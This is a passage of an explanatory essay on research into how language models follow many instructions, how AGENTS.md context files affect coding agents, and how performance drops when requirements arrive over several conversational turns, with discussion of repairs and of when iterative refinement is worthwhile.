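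Yet in Vasileva's test, the same GPT-5.5 satisfied every instruction in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. One reason for the difference is that Vasileva counted only answers that satisfied every instruction, while Arize scored the share of words included. At 5,000 words, a score of 99% still means that 50 are missing, so Arize's best result would count as a failure if every word mattered. The tests also used different kinds of instructions. A model can satisfy "include the word *revenue*" in one sentence, but a ban on the letter "e" applies to every word, and an exact number of paragraphs depends on the whole text. In Vasileva's data, instructions about structure lost twice as much of their initial success rate with each added instruction as those about single words did.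 Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found, in a test with up to 20 constraints, that compliance varied with the type and position of the constraints as well as their number.

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to define a unit of load that would allow fair comparisons. The model receives a text of random words and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. Every rule is equally simple, and a program can check each replacement. In 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle 18 or 19.

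A follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), tested seven mostly small models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA and put their capacities at 10 to 36 rules. It used a 50% success level and a revised statistical method, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Replacing words in nonsense is also very different from ordinary work, and neither study shows how many "rules" the shop owner's prompt contains.

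The follow-up is more useful for separating three kinds of error. A model can lose its place in the text, apply a rule wrongly, or change a word that no rule mentions. In a subset of GPT-4o mini's answers, the unwanted changes outnumbered the failed replacements, and the original scoring had missed all of them. Most tests of instruction-following check only what the prompt asked for, so they miss such changes too. An extra sentence in the prompt can reduce unrequested changes. Kutomanov cites an experiment on code repair by Zhu and colleagues in which one instruction to preserve the original code cut unnecessary edits by about a third.

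Presentation makes less difference than the number of instructions. Eliav wrote the same list of instructions with markdown headings and bullets, as plain text, as prose and as a table, and no format was reliably best. Moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others. At 80 instructions, almost every essay violated at least one, regardless of arrangement. In Vasileva's experiments, asking the model to plan first had no effect. Letting it correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, led it to follow only one or two more instructions.

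None of these experiments includes Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Their limits are probably higher, judging by the jump between 2025 and 2026. The decline has appeared in every generation so far, but the exact thresholds soon go out of date.

### When the problem isn't capacity

Two instructions may conflict. If the shop owner asks for the newest row and also says that no customer's phone number may be lost, the model can't obey both literally when the newest row has no number. A more capable model couldn't either, and *p*ⁿ doesn't apply because the chance of satisfying both is zero. The owner has to decide which instruction to relax, as she did when she told the model to copy in the newest number from an older row.

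Vasileva, like Harada and colleagues, removed conflicting combinations before testing, so both sets of results describe only capacity. Vasileva's software rejected as conflicting about 32% of random combinations of four instructions and about 98% of combinations of twelve. Those instructions were strict rules about the form of one short text, and ordinary requirements conflict less often, but the number of pairs that could conflict grows quickly, from 45 among 10 instructions to 190 among 20. In Yang and colleagues' study, the request for skimmable product descriptions conflicted with other formatting requirements. An author who adds one line at a time may never compare the new line with all the old ones.

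Irrelevant text gives the model more to read without adding a requirement, and moderate amounts seem to do little harm when the task is to find a fact. In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models an invented encyclopedia and asked about single entries, so nearly all of the prompt was irrelevant to any one question. Every model answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly with prompts of up to a nominal 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 67% to 87% correctly, depending on the format. Many of its errors were statements that it had too little information, and no model made up an answer to a question about a missing fact.

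A few pages of background are therefore unlikely to make a current model miss the shop owner's rules. But an unnecessary instruction can do more harm than an unnecessary fact, because the model may follow it.

### Instructions that apply to every task

Standing instruction files are a good place to look for this effect. Many software teams keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. A coding agent reads the file at the start of each task. The file typically describes the project, the commands for running tests and the team's conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

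Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They used 300 tasks from popular projects without such files and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Four coding agents, running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, worked either without a file or with a model-generated one. The second set of tasks was also tested with the developers' own files. A task counted as solved if the agent's work passed hidden tests.

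Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while the generated files lowered it by 0.5% in one group and 2% in the other. None of these differences was statistically significant. The effect on cost was clearer, with generated files raising it by 20% to 23% and developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, but the extra activity didn't solve more tasks. Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help the agents reach the relevant files sooner either, presumably because an agent can look at the folders itself. Gloaguen and colleagues advise teams to include only information missing from the project's other documentation,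 such as unusual conventions.

A smaller study with newer models reached a similar result. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three projects. Sonnet passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Khatri estimates that detecting a true difference of ten points would take at least 120 tasks, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The files may have made so little difference because, in the failures that came closest to passing, the agents had made design or implementation mistakes that the files' information wouldn't have prevented.

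One line did seem to help, a warning in one project's file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Sonnet ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and its working time fell by about a quarter. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, and GPT-5.5's working time didn't change. But the warning contains a fact that an agent would otherwise discover only by waiting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a short command specific to one project may save more work than it adds, while a standing file in general has to justify being included in every task.

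Both experiments scored whether the code worked. A team may also want consistent names or a particular tool, which hidden tests don't measure, so the results are a reason to shorten these files rather than delete them. A team should also repeat its checks when it changes models. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found lower compliance in Claude Opus 4.6 than in Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its one set of tasks, although Opus is the larger model.

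### Choosing what to state

Yang and colleagues tested whether it helps to state only some of the requirements. They started with prompts that stated 19 requirements and had a search program try different subsets on Llama 3.3. The program scored each subset by compliance with all the requirements, stated or not. The resulting prompts were 43% shorter, and average compliance rose by 3.8%. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where compliance rose from 83.5% to 92.2%, while compliance for travel advice hardly changed. The program dropped 77% of the format requirements, the kind that models are best at meeting by default. An OpenAI tool that rewrites prompts without testing them made the prompts at least twice as long and changed average compliance by no more than two points.

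The same study allows a rough estimate of when an instruction is worth adding. GPT-4o's average compliance fell from 98.7% with one instruction to 85.0% with 19, or about 0.76 points for each instruction added. If the decline was steady, a nineteenth instruction lowered compliance with the other 18 by a combined 14 points or so, and it was worth including only if it raised compliance with its own requirement by more than that. Compliance with the added instruction would be about 85%, so the model had to meet the requirement less than about 71% of the time by default for the instruction to be worth adding. This threshold will differ for a newer model, and it is much higher in a short prompt, where an extra instruction has very little effect on compliance with the others.

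The estimate also treats all requirements as equally important, which they rarely are. Yang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that must not suggest dangerous activities. The assistant may almost never suggest them by default, but one failure could be serious enough to justify the instruction. Testing for such rare failures takes many runs. If 20 runs without the instruction all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

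With that exception, the evidence supports stating what the model would probably get wrong and leaving out what it does anyway. The first group includes facts the model can't know, such as the date format in the shop owner's website file, and conditions that apply to only a few cases, such as the blank email addresses. It also includes points on which her wishes differ from common practice. For example, most people who remove duplicates want as few rows as possible, but she would rather make an extra phone call than lose a customer.

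She probably doesn't need the instruction to ignore extra spaces. She can check by deleting it and running the prompt on a few rows with stray spaces. A developer can do the same on a larger scale, but should keep testing for the deleted requirement, because the next version of the model may behave differently.

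## Giving the same information at once or over several turns

Once the shop owner has chosen her rules, she can send them in one message or mention them one at a time while the model works. The model ends up with the same rules either way, but a conversation also contains its earlier replies, most of which it wrote before it had all the rules. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how this affects the final answer, and several later studies have reused its method.

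### Five ways to deliver one problem

The experiment uses tasks that already have a complete instruction and a known way of grading the answer. One is a school maths problem about how long Jay needs to accumulate 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

The researchers split each instruction into pieces called shards. The first shard of Jay's problem is the question of how long he will need to get ready for the snowball fight. The other four give the facts that he is preparing to fight his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the shard about melting will probably give an answer of three hours.

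| Setting | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
| Concatenated | All the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list |
| Sharded | At most one new piece per turn |
| Recap | A sharded conversation, then a final message that repeats every piece |
| Snowball | A sharded conversation in which each message also repeats the earlier pieces |

The concatenated setting, which gives the model all the pieces at once as a list, tests whether splitting the instruction lost information. If a model does well with the list but badly in the conversation, the pieces must contain enough information. The researchers kept an instruction only if models scored at least 80% as well with the list as with the original wording, which partly explains why the list and the original wording produce similar scores.

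In a sharded conversation, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the whole instruction and chooses the piece that best fits the conversation so far. For example, it can supply the detail about whether any snowballs melt in response to a question from the tested model. The tested model gets no warning that more information is coming. Software grades each of its answers, and the conversation ends after a correct answer or when no pieces are left. A manual check found simulation errors that disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of conversations.

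Only the best answer in each conversation counts. Laban and colleagues point out that this favours the sharded setting, because a model that receives five pieces has up to five attempts, compared with one in the full and concatenated settings.

The main experiment compared the first three settings on 600 instructions from six kinds of task. The models had to write Python functions, database queries and commands for software tools, solve maths problems, describe tables, and summarise documents. With 15 models and ten runs of each combination, this came to more than 200,000 conversations.

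### How much the models lost

On average, models scored 39% lower in sharded conversations than with full instructions. With the concatenated list they kept 95.1% of their full score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. All 15 models did worse on every task they attempted. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score with full instructions, and its results on a scale from 0 to 100 are typical:

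| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Tool commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Table descriptions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Had the models become incapable of the tasks, or only inconsistent? To separate the two, Laban and colleagues calculated three figures from the ten scores for each instruction:

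- Average performance is the mean of the ten scores.
- Aptitude is their 90th percentile, which is roughly how well the model does when things go well.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between good runs and bad ones.

Suppose two models both average 60. The first always solves the same six problems out of ten and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves each problem in six runs out of ten, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

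Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the full to the sharded setting, while unreliability rose by 112%. In sharded conversations, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. With single prompts, the more capable models were also more reliable, but in sharded conversations all 15 models were about equally unreliable.

The definition of aptitude makes this contrast look sharper than it is. On a pass-or-fail task, aptitude stays at 100 if at least two of the ten runs succeed. If a model goes from ten successes to two, the whole decline counts as unreliability and none as lost aptitude. The figures do show that models can often still solve the problem in a sharded conversation, but a user who has only one conversation cares more about the average.

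Lowering the temperature to make the output less random doesn't make sharded conversations reliable. With full instructions, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, unreliability was still 29.7 points with both the model and the simulated user at 0. Even at that setting, one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

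The loss appears as soon as there are two messages. Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions and split each into between one and eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference once there is more than one. GPT-4o-mini's results fit that conclusion, with no clear trend in unreliability beyond three pieces, but GPT-4o's unreliability mostly kept rising. A user who can't send everything at once may therefore still benefit from sending fewer messages.

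Giving the information over several turns doesn't lower scores on every task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also translated ten-sentence German documents, receiving two more sentences at each turn, and scored about as well as when they had the whole document at once. A new sentence hardly affects the translation of the earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the entire answer to Jay's problem. The shop owner's task is more like Jay's, because a new rule about matching can change which rows are kept throughout the file.

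### Results for newer models

The newest of the 15 models date from spring 2025. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) gave the study one of two top awards at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They acknowledged concerns that the models were dated but considered the conclusions still relevant.

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the original 39% is a comparison with the full instruction, while the news report describes the retest as a comparison with the concatenated list. Measured against the list, the original loss would have been about 36%.

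Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same tasks on five models and graded the last answer instead of the best one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between full and sharded scores was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. These differences in score aren't comparable with the percentages above, but they give some idea of progress, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was 29% smaller. Grok 4.5 had the best scores with full instructions but a larger gap than GPT-5.6 Luna, so the model that does best with a single prompt doesn't necessarily lose the least over several turns.

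Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a less encouraging result in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. On four of the tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with full instructions and 48.5% in sharded conversations, a relative loss of 47%. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini lost 38%. Liu and colleagues left out table descriptions and summaries, where the original losses were often smaller. Without those two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss in the original experiment would rise from about 35% to 44%.

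The loss also depends on what the model has to produce. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 factual questions over several turns. Each question required combining several facts, such as one about a programme created by whoever voices a certain character. A search system supplied relevant documents before each reply. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, splitting the question lowered answer quality by an average of 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Unreliability between runs rose by 47%. The loss may have been smaller because a short factual answer is easier to replace than a half-written program.

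The loss has therefore shrunk in some tests without disappearing. None of these results covers Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### When users change their minds

In the original experiment, the user only adds information, but real users also change their minds. The shop owner might ask for the oldest row, then decide on the newest, and ask for a column of postcodes, then drop it.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test called IntentFlux, in which a simulated user replaces some requirements, withdraws others, and then asks for the final answer without repeating what still applies. They included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. The test has three difficulty levels, with more reversals at each higher level.

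The experiment tested eight recent models on 125 tasks and counted only fully correct answers. About a third of the tasks are scored on a scale, and answers to them rarely get full marks, so the practical maximum is around 66%.

| Model | Final request in one message | Easy changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 26.4% |
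| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 19.2% |

Harder conversations were also longer, so the researchers checked whether length alone explained the lower scores. They gave a model the complete final request in its first message, followed by enough neutral messages to match the length of the conversations in which the request changed. The model's mean score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 from a single prompt and 0.469 in the conversations with changes. Length therefore lowered the score only slightly when the model had the whole request at the start and nothing changed.

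The test is deliberately severe. Hard conversations averaged 37 turns in calibration runs, and few people would make so many changes without restating what they wanted. Still, the test shows that a model can act on an old requirement even when the current one is in its context window. In many tool-command tasks, the model had the new value but put it in the wrong place, so deleting a requirement wasn't always the main difficulty.

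### Why the final answer goes wrong

By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the model has all the information. Laban and colleagues looked through their transcripts for reasons why it still fails, and one possible reason is that it answers too early. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first answer came in the first fifth of the turns, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Only the best attempt counts, so an early wrong answer doesn't directly lower the score, but it presumably does harm by influencing later answers. However, early answers are only correlated with lower scores, and some problems may both lead to early guesses and be harder to solve.

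Later answers also tended to keep material from earlier ones. Correct Python programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations and 668 with full instructions. For example, a model that first assumes a list might contain text may keep the code for handling text after learning that the list contains only numbers.

The models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, which supplied new documents at each turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the last turn and 8% were to those from the second or third.

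Li and colleagues directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished sharded conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write its final answer again.

Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, an increase equal to about a seventh of the average gap between full and sharded scores. This small average change combines large gains and large losses. On pass-or-fail tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores for tool commands rose by 0.223, while those for code fell by 0.133, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful drafts. The edit can also make the user's messages harder to understand, since a message like "yes, that one" is unclear without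 the question it answers.

Shortening the history didn't cause the gains. On a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated the replacement word to match the word count of each original reply, and the improvement was almost identical.

They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score. That figure overstates the influence of a single reply, because there were about six replacements to try per conversation and a failed conversation can succeed on a second attempt by chance. A fairer comparison used 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations, in which the model also rewrote its later replies without any replacement. Compared with rewriting alone, replacing a reply raised the score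 by 0.085 on average. Of 219 replacements, 57 helped, 35 did harm and 127 made no difference.

A reply's position in the conversation was a poor predictor of whether it mattered, so deleting the oldest replies, for example, would discard good drafts along with bad assumptions.

Removing the earlier replies recovered little of the loss on average, so they are only part of the explanation. Scattering the requirements over several messages also seems to matter. In the recap setting, where the final message repeats all the pieces but the old replies remain, GPT-4o recovered about half of its loss. With the concatenated list, which has all the pieces and no old replies, it recovered nearly all of it. These figures come from different experiments, so they don't show exactly how much each cause contributes.

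### The claim that better models can't help

Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the model misinterprets what the user means. When the simulated user adds a detail without commenting on the draft, the model may treat this as approval. They also consider early guesses reasonable, because training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones. Both points are plausible and fit the finding that answers build on earlier mistakes.

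They go further and argue that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap. Their argument separates working out the task from doing it. If *C* is the conversation so far, *I* is what the user wants and *R* is the model's reply, then

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*),

where the sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's ability to do a clearly defined task, and the second is its ability to infer the task from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that the second factor has a ceiling because users leave things out. A model then falls back on what an average user would want, and a larger model only gets better at predicting the average user.

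This is a good description of the first turn. No model can know that Jay's snowballs melt before someone mentions it. But it can't explain a wrong answer at the last turn of this experiment, when the user has mentioned everything. Let *s* stand for all the pieces and *a* for the model's earlier replies. In information theory, the entropy *H* measures how uncertain an ideal reader would be, and additional text can't increase it on average:

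*H*(*I* | *s*, *a*) ≤ *H*(*I* | *s*).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty left by the concatenated list. Models given this list keep about 95% of their full score. An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well at the end of the sharded conversation as with the list. Real models do worse because of how they use the conversation, and training can change that. Liu and colleagues write later in the paper that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how to apply them.

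As evidence, Liu and colleagues cite a "strikingly constant" degradation of about 60% across the models in Laban and colleagues' original experiment. They appear to have misread the last column of the main table, which gives the share of the full score that each model *kept*, although the caption describes it as a drop. The shares average 61%, which matches the reported loss of 39%. The losses aren't especially constant either, ranging from 34% to about 50%. The introduction to Liu and colleagues' own paper puts the degradation at about 30%.

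GPT-5.2's poor result suggests that greater capability doesn't automatically remove the problem. Training still might, since it has already removed most of the problem on one task in experiments with much smaller models.

The benchmark also can't test the part of the theory about individual users' habits, because the same program plays every user. One rule that Liu and colleagues' system derived from past conversations is to collect the details the user gave and ignore the model's replies. That rule would help with any user, whatever their habits.

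### What the repairs recover

The simplest fix is to repeat the requirements. Laban and colleagues tested this on the four pass-or-fail tasks. Liu and colleagues used the same tasks to test automatic summaries, a memory system and rewriting by a second model. The last column shows how much of the difference between the sharded and full scores each fix recovered.

| Repair | Model | Sharded | Repaired | Full | Loss recovered |
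|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat earlier pieces at every turn | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 | 18% |
| Restate everything at the end | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 | 52% |
| Put the full list in a new conversation | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 90.9 | 93.0 | 94% |
| Summarise the conversation | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 54.7 | 86.9 | 3% |
| Retrieve stored facts from a memory system | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 9% |
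| Have a second model rewrite the request | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 61% |

In the second and third rows, the model gets the same list, first after the failed conversation and then on its own. GPT-4o failed in about 41% of sharded conversations, and the final restatement fixed roughly 43% of those failures. Giving the list in a new conversation should have fixed at least 78% of them, because GPT-4o failed on only 9.1% of list prompts overall. The restatement did less well than a fresh start even though the model was also told that its earlier answers were wrong.

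Anthropic advises starting a new session after two failed corrections, and these figures support this advice for tasks with a known answer. OpenAI's advice to stay in the same thread also has some support, since in Li and colleagues' experiment, removing the earlier replies made code worse. If a draft is mostly right, the user can paste it into the new session along with the requirements.

Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said so far into a list and pasting it into a new chat. How well this works depends on the list's accuracy, and the 94% in the table is for a perfect list. A summary of the *whole* conversation may preserve the model's wrong assumptions alongside the user's requirements, which could be why summaries did so badly in Liu and colleagues' test. The shop owner should ask for a list of only what she said, and delete anything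 else that appears in it.

Summaries didn't help in IntentFlux either. A system that kept a running summary scored 0.354, compared with 0.367 for the unmodified conversation, and one that compacted the history scored 0.392. Zhang and colleagues' system, StateForge, updates a list of current requirements after every message, removing whatever the user has withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it. It scored 0.467, but the researchers couldn't show that it outperformed restating the requirements with the same amount of computing.

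Given the exact final requirements with the old conversation still in place, the model scored 0.549, far below its 0.778 from a single prompt. That is a recovery of about 44%, similar to GPT-4o's after a final restatement. Restating can work better in other settings. In a separate test with live tools, one model lost 0.103 points of partial credit when the user changed her mind, and a complete restatement at the end removed the loss. Handa and Azad also found that repeating earlier information nearly closed the gap for some of their search systems.

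Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which the first model then answered. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5 to 72.6 and DeepSeek V3.2's, in reasoning mode, from 60.8 to 81.9. The second model followed rules derived from five failed conversations per task and their original full instructions. It therefore had examples of how to undo this particular way of splitting instructions, and might do less well with real conversations.

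In Laban and colleagues' experiment, telling the tested model that the user would probably reveal the task over several turns raised scores by only about 1%. Training is more promising. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small models in two stages, using maths problems like Jay's. In the first stage, the models learned to wait or ask for missing details until they had all the information. This made them hold back too often, so in the second stage they learned to answer well once the information was complete.

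For that second stage, the researchers ran each model on two versions of the same problem: the concatenated list and the sharded conversation, which included the model's own replies. At each token of the final answer, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens in the two versions. They then trained the model to bring its probabilities in the conversation closer to those it had with the list. The loss was the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. Because the model's own probabilities with the list served as the target, the method didn't need a stronger model that was already good at conversation.

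Before training, the models scored at least 31% lower on maths problems split over several turns than on problems given in a single prompt. After training, their scores on the split problems rose to between 92% and 100% of their original single-prompt scores, closing 75% to 100% of the gap. Their conversations used up to a third fewer tokens. With a little further training, most of the improvement carried over to database queries and tool commands.

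This is the clearest evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim, because the trained models received no extra information and were no larger than before. It doesn't show that the method would work as well for a frontier model or a real user. The training conversations always supplied the missing details eventually, while someone who asks a short question may have nothing to add and just want an answer. *SeDT* (2026) objects that fine-tuning needs suitable data for each task and has to be repeated for every new model.

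### What the simulations leave out

Laban and colleagues believe real conversations probably go worse than their simulated ones. Their scoring is generous, and their simulated user always states the goal in the first message, eventually supplies every detail, and never misunderstands the model or gives up.

But the simulated user is less helpful than a real one in that it doesn't correct the model's wrong assumptions, as Liu and colleagues point out. If the model says that Jay needs three hours, the simulated user may just mention that snowballs melt, as if adding a new fact. The shop owner reacted to each mistake she noticed, and she could have sent a fifth message after a bad fourth answer. In the experiment, the conversation ends in failure when the pieces run out. It is therefore unclear whether the 39% is too high or too low for real users.

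The tasks also have answers that software can grade, or at least reference texts for comparison. The experiments therefore don't show that early answers are harmful in work such as choosing a name for a shop, where a wrong guess may still be useful because it shows the person what she doesn't like.

The most important limit of these experiments is that the researchers created every conversation by splitting up a complete instruction. The experiments therefore measure how much worse models do when they receive known requirements late. The shop owner couldn't have included all her rules in her first request, because some of them came from seeing the model's mistakes.

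## What conversation adds and what each turn costs

The usual case for refinement, which means changing a request or a result over several turns after seeing an answer, starts from experiences like the shop owner's. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People often don't know that they have a requirement until they see a result that breaks it.
2. Nobody can write down a requirement in advance without knowing about it.
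3. So some tasks need more than one turn.

If the argument is sound, the lower scores in sharded conversations are a price that users sometimes have to pay.

### Do people know what they want?

Software designers have long doubted that a design can simply follow from a finished specification. In the 1980s, Parnas and Clements gave seven reasons why it never does in *A Rational Design Process*. The people who commission a system mostly don't know exactly what they want, and can't tell the designers everything they do know. Designers also learn many details only while building, and some of these overturn earlier decisions. The other reasons include the limits of human attention and changes in the outside world. Parnas and Clements conclude that no system has ever been built in the ideal order, and that probably none will be.

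They argue from experience, without data, and they have large systems in mind. But the shop owner ran into the first two problems while merging just two spreadsheets. She hadn't mentioned that a married couple shared an email address, and she found out how the model handled changed phone numbers only when she saw the merged file.

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) describes a further difficulty with language models, which is that a person has to imagine what the model could produce before seeing any of it. The paper divides this "gulf of envisioning" into three gaps: not knowing what the task should involve, how to word it, or what to expect from the output. One of its examples is explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. Someone making the sandwich notices each missing step, but someone who only gives instructions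 gets no such reminders. If the owner had merged the files by hand, she would probably have stopped at the Reeds, because she knows they are two people.

*OOPrompt* (2026) describes the same process in a study where participants revised prompts while thinking aloud. Their goals became more defined through the interaction, usually within five rounds. But the tasks had no strict requirements, so the study can't show whether the later goals led to better results.

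Seeing a result doesn't always help. Subramonyam and colleagues point to older research in which people became attached to the first solution they saw and made small improvements to it instead of looking for a different one. They also argue that someone who has stated only a goal will struggle to judge the output. A user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets a pleasant, generic toast may accept it without realising that she would have liked a joke about golf. People with the vaguest intentions depend most on seeing a result, but may be the worst at noticing what is wrong with it. This argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often the problem occurs with language models.

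### Could they have written it down anyway?

The second premise is true of one person at one moment, but the requirement could still have been in the prompt. Although the owner hadn't thought about blank email addresses, a colleague given ten rows to merge could have raised the problem, and so could a model that interviewed the owner. Neither method can supply a preference that forms only when she sees the options, or a fact that emerges during the work.

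Also, the conclusion is only that someone must look at a result, and they can do that outside the conversation that produces the final version. The owner can run a rough merge on 20 rows, see what goes wrong, and then write a complete prompt for a new session.

Parnas and Clements recommend something similar, which they call faking a rational process. Designers try to write the requirements first and mark the places where information is missing. When they learn something new, they correct the documents, so that the final version reads as if the design had followed from the requirements. Mathematicians do the same when they publish a polished proof instead of an account of how they found it. The designers should also record the alternatives they rejected and why, because someone will later wonder about them.

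Their ideal requirements document is complete if any product that satisfies every statement in it is acceptable, which is close to the definition of a complete prompt. They don't expect anyone to write one at the start of a real project, but they think trying is worthwhile because looking for facts early reduces backtracking. An argument for refinement therefore doesn't justify starting with a vague request.

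### A logo, a bug fix and a tax calculation

The argument works well for a logo. The owner can say that her logo must be legible on a paper bag and use no more than two colours, but she probably can't describe the shape she will like. She can recognise it when she sees it, and she learns something about her taste from each design she rejects. She should ask for several very different designs before adjusting one, to reduce the risk of fixation.

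Now suppose that her web shop rejects customers whose names contain an apostrophe. She knows the main requirement, that Mrs O'Brien can place an order, but not where the fault lies or what else depends on that code. A coding agent can find this out by running the program, reading the error and trying again. This may take many rounds, but the owner doesn't have to take part in them. She has to take part only if the agent finds something that someone must decide, such as whether to change older orders that list the customer as "OBrien". An instruction to leave existing records alone and report any problem would cover even that.

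For a tax calculation, the law and the owner's records determine the right answer before she writes the prompt. As with the logo, there are requirements she doesn't know about, but here she won't discover them by looking at the result. If the model leaves out a deduction, she sees a plausible number. She might notice if her bill were twice last year's, but not if it were 4% too high. The first premise fails in this case, and further turns help only if she or the model brings in something new, such as a missing receipt or the current rules.

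Usage data fit this contrast. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated each conversation on a five-point scale for how much it left to the model's judgement. Calculations, translations, and questions and answers left the least, while apps, websites, games and presentations left the most. However, the ratings do not measure whether users discovered new requirements when they saw the result.

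### Finding words that the other side understands

Another reason to take several turns is that a person who knows exactly what she wants may still not know which description the listener will understand. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied this with eight pairs of students. The two students in a pair sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 cards showing tangram figures, which are abstract silhouettes made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk freely, and they did the task six times with a new order each time.

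In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the sixth round, the description was "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure in the first round, and 8 words and about one turn in the last. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this by a principle of least collaborative effort. Speakers try to minimise the work both people do, from the first attempt at a description until they agree on it. A more careful first description usually needs less repair, but speakers often don't give one because they have too little time to plan, the full description is too complex to take in at once, or they don't know what the listener will accept. In such cases, it takes less work to try a rough phrase and repair it.

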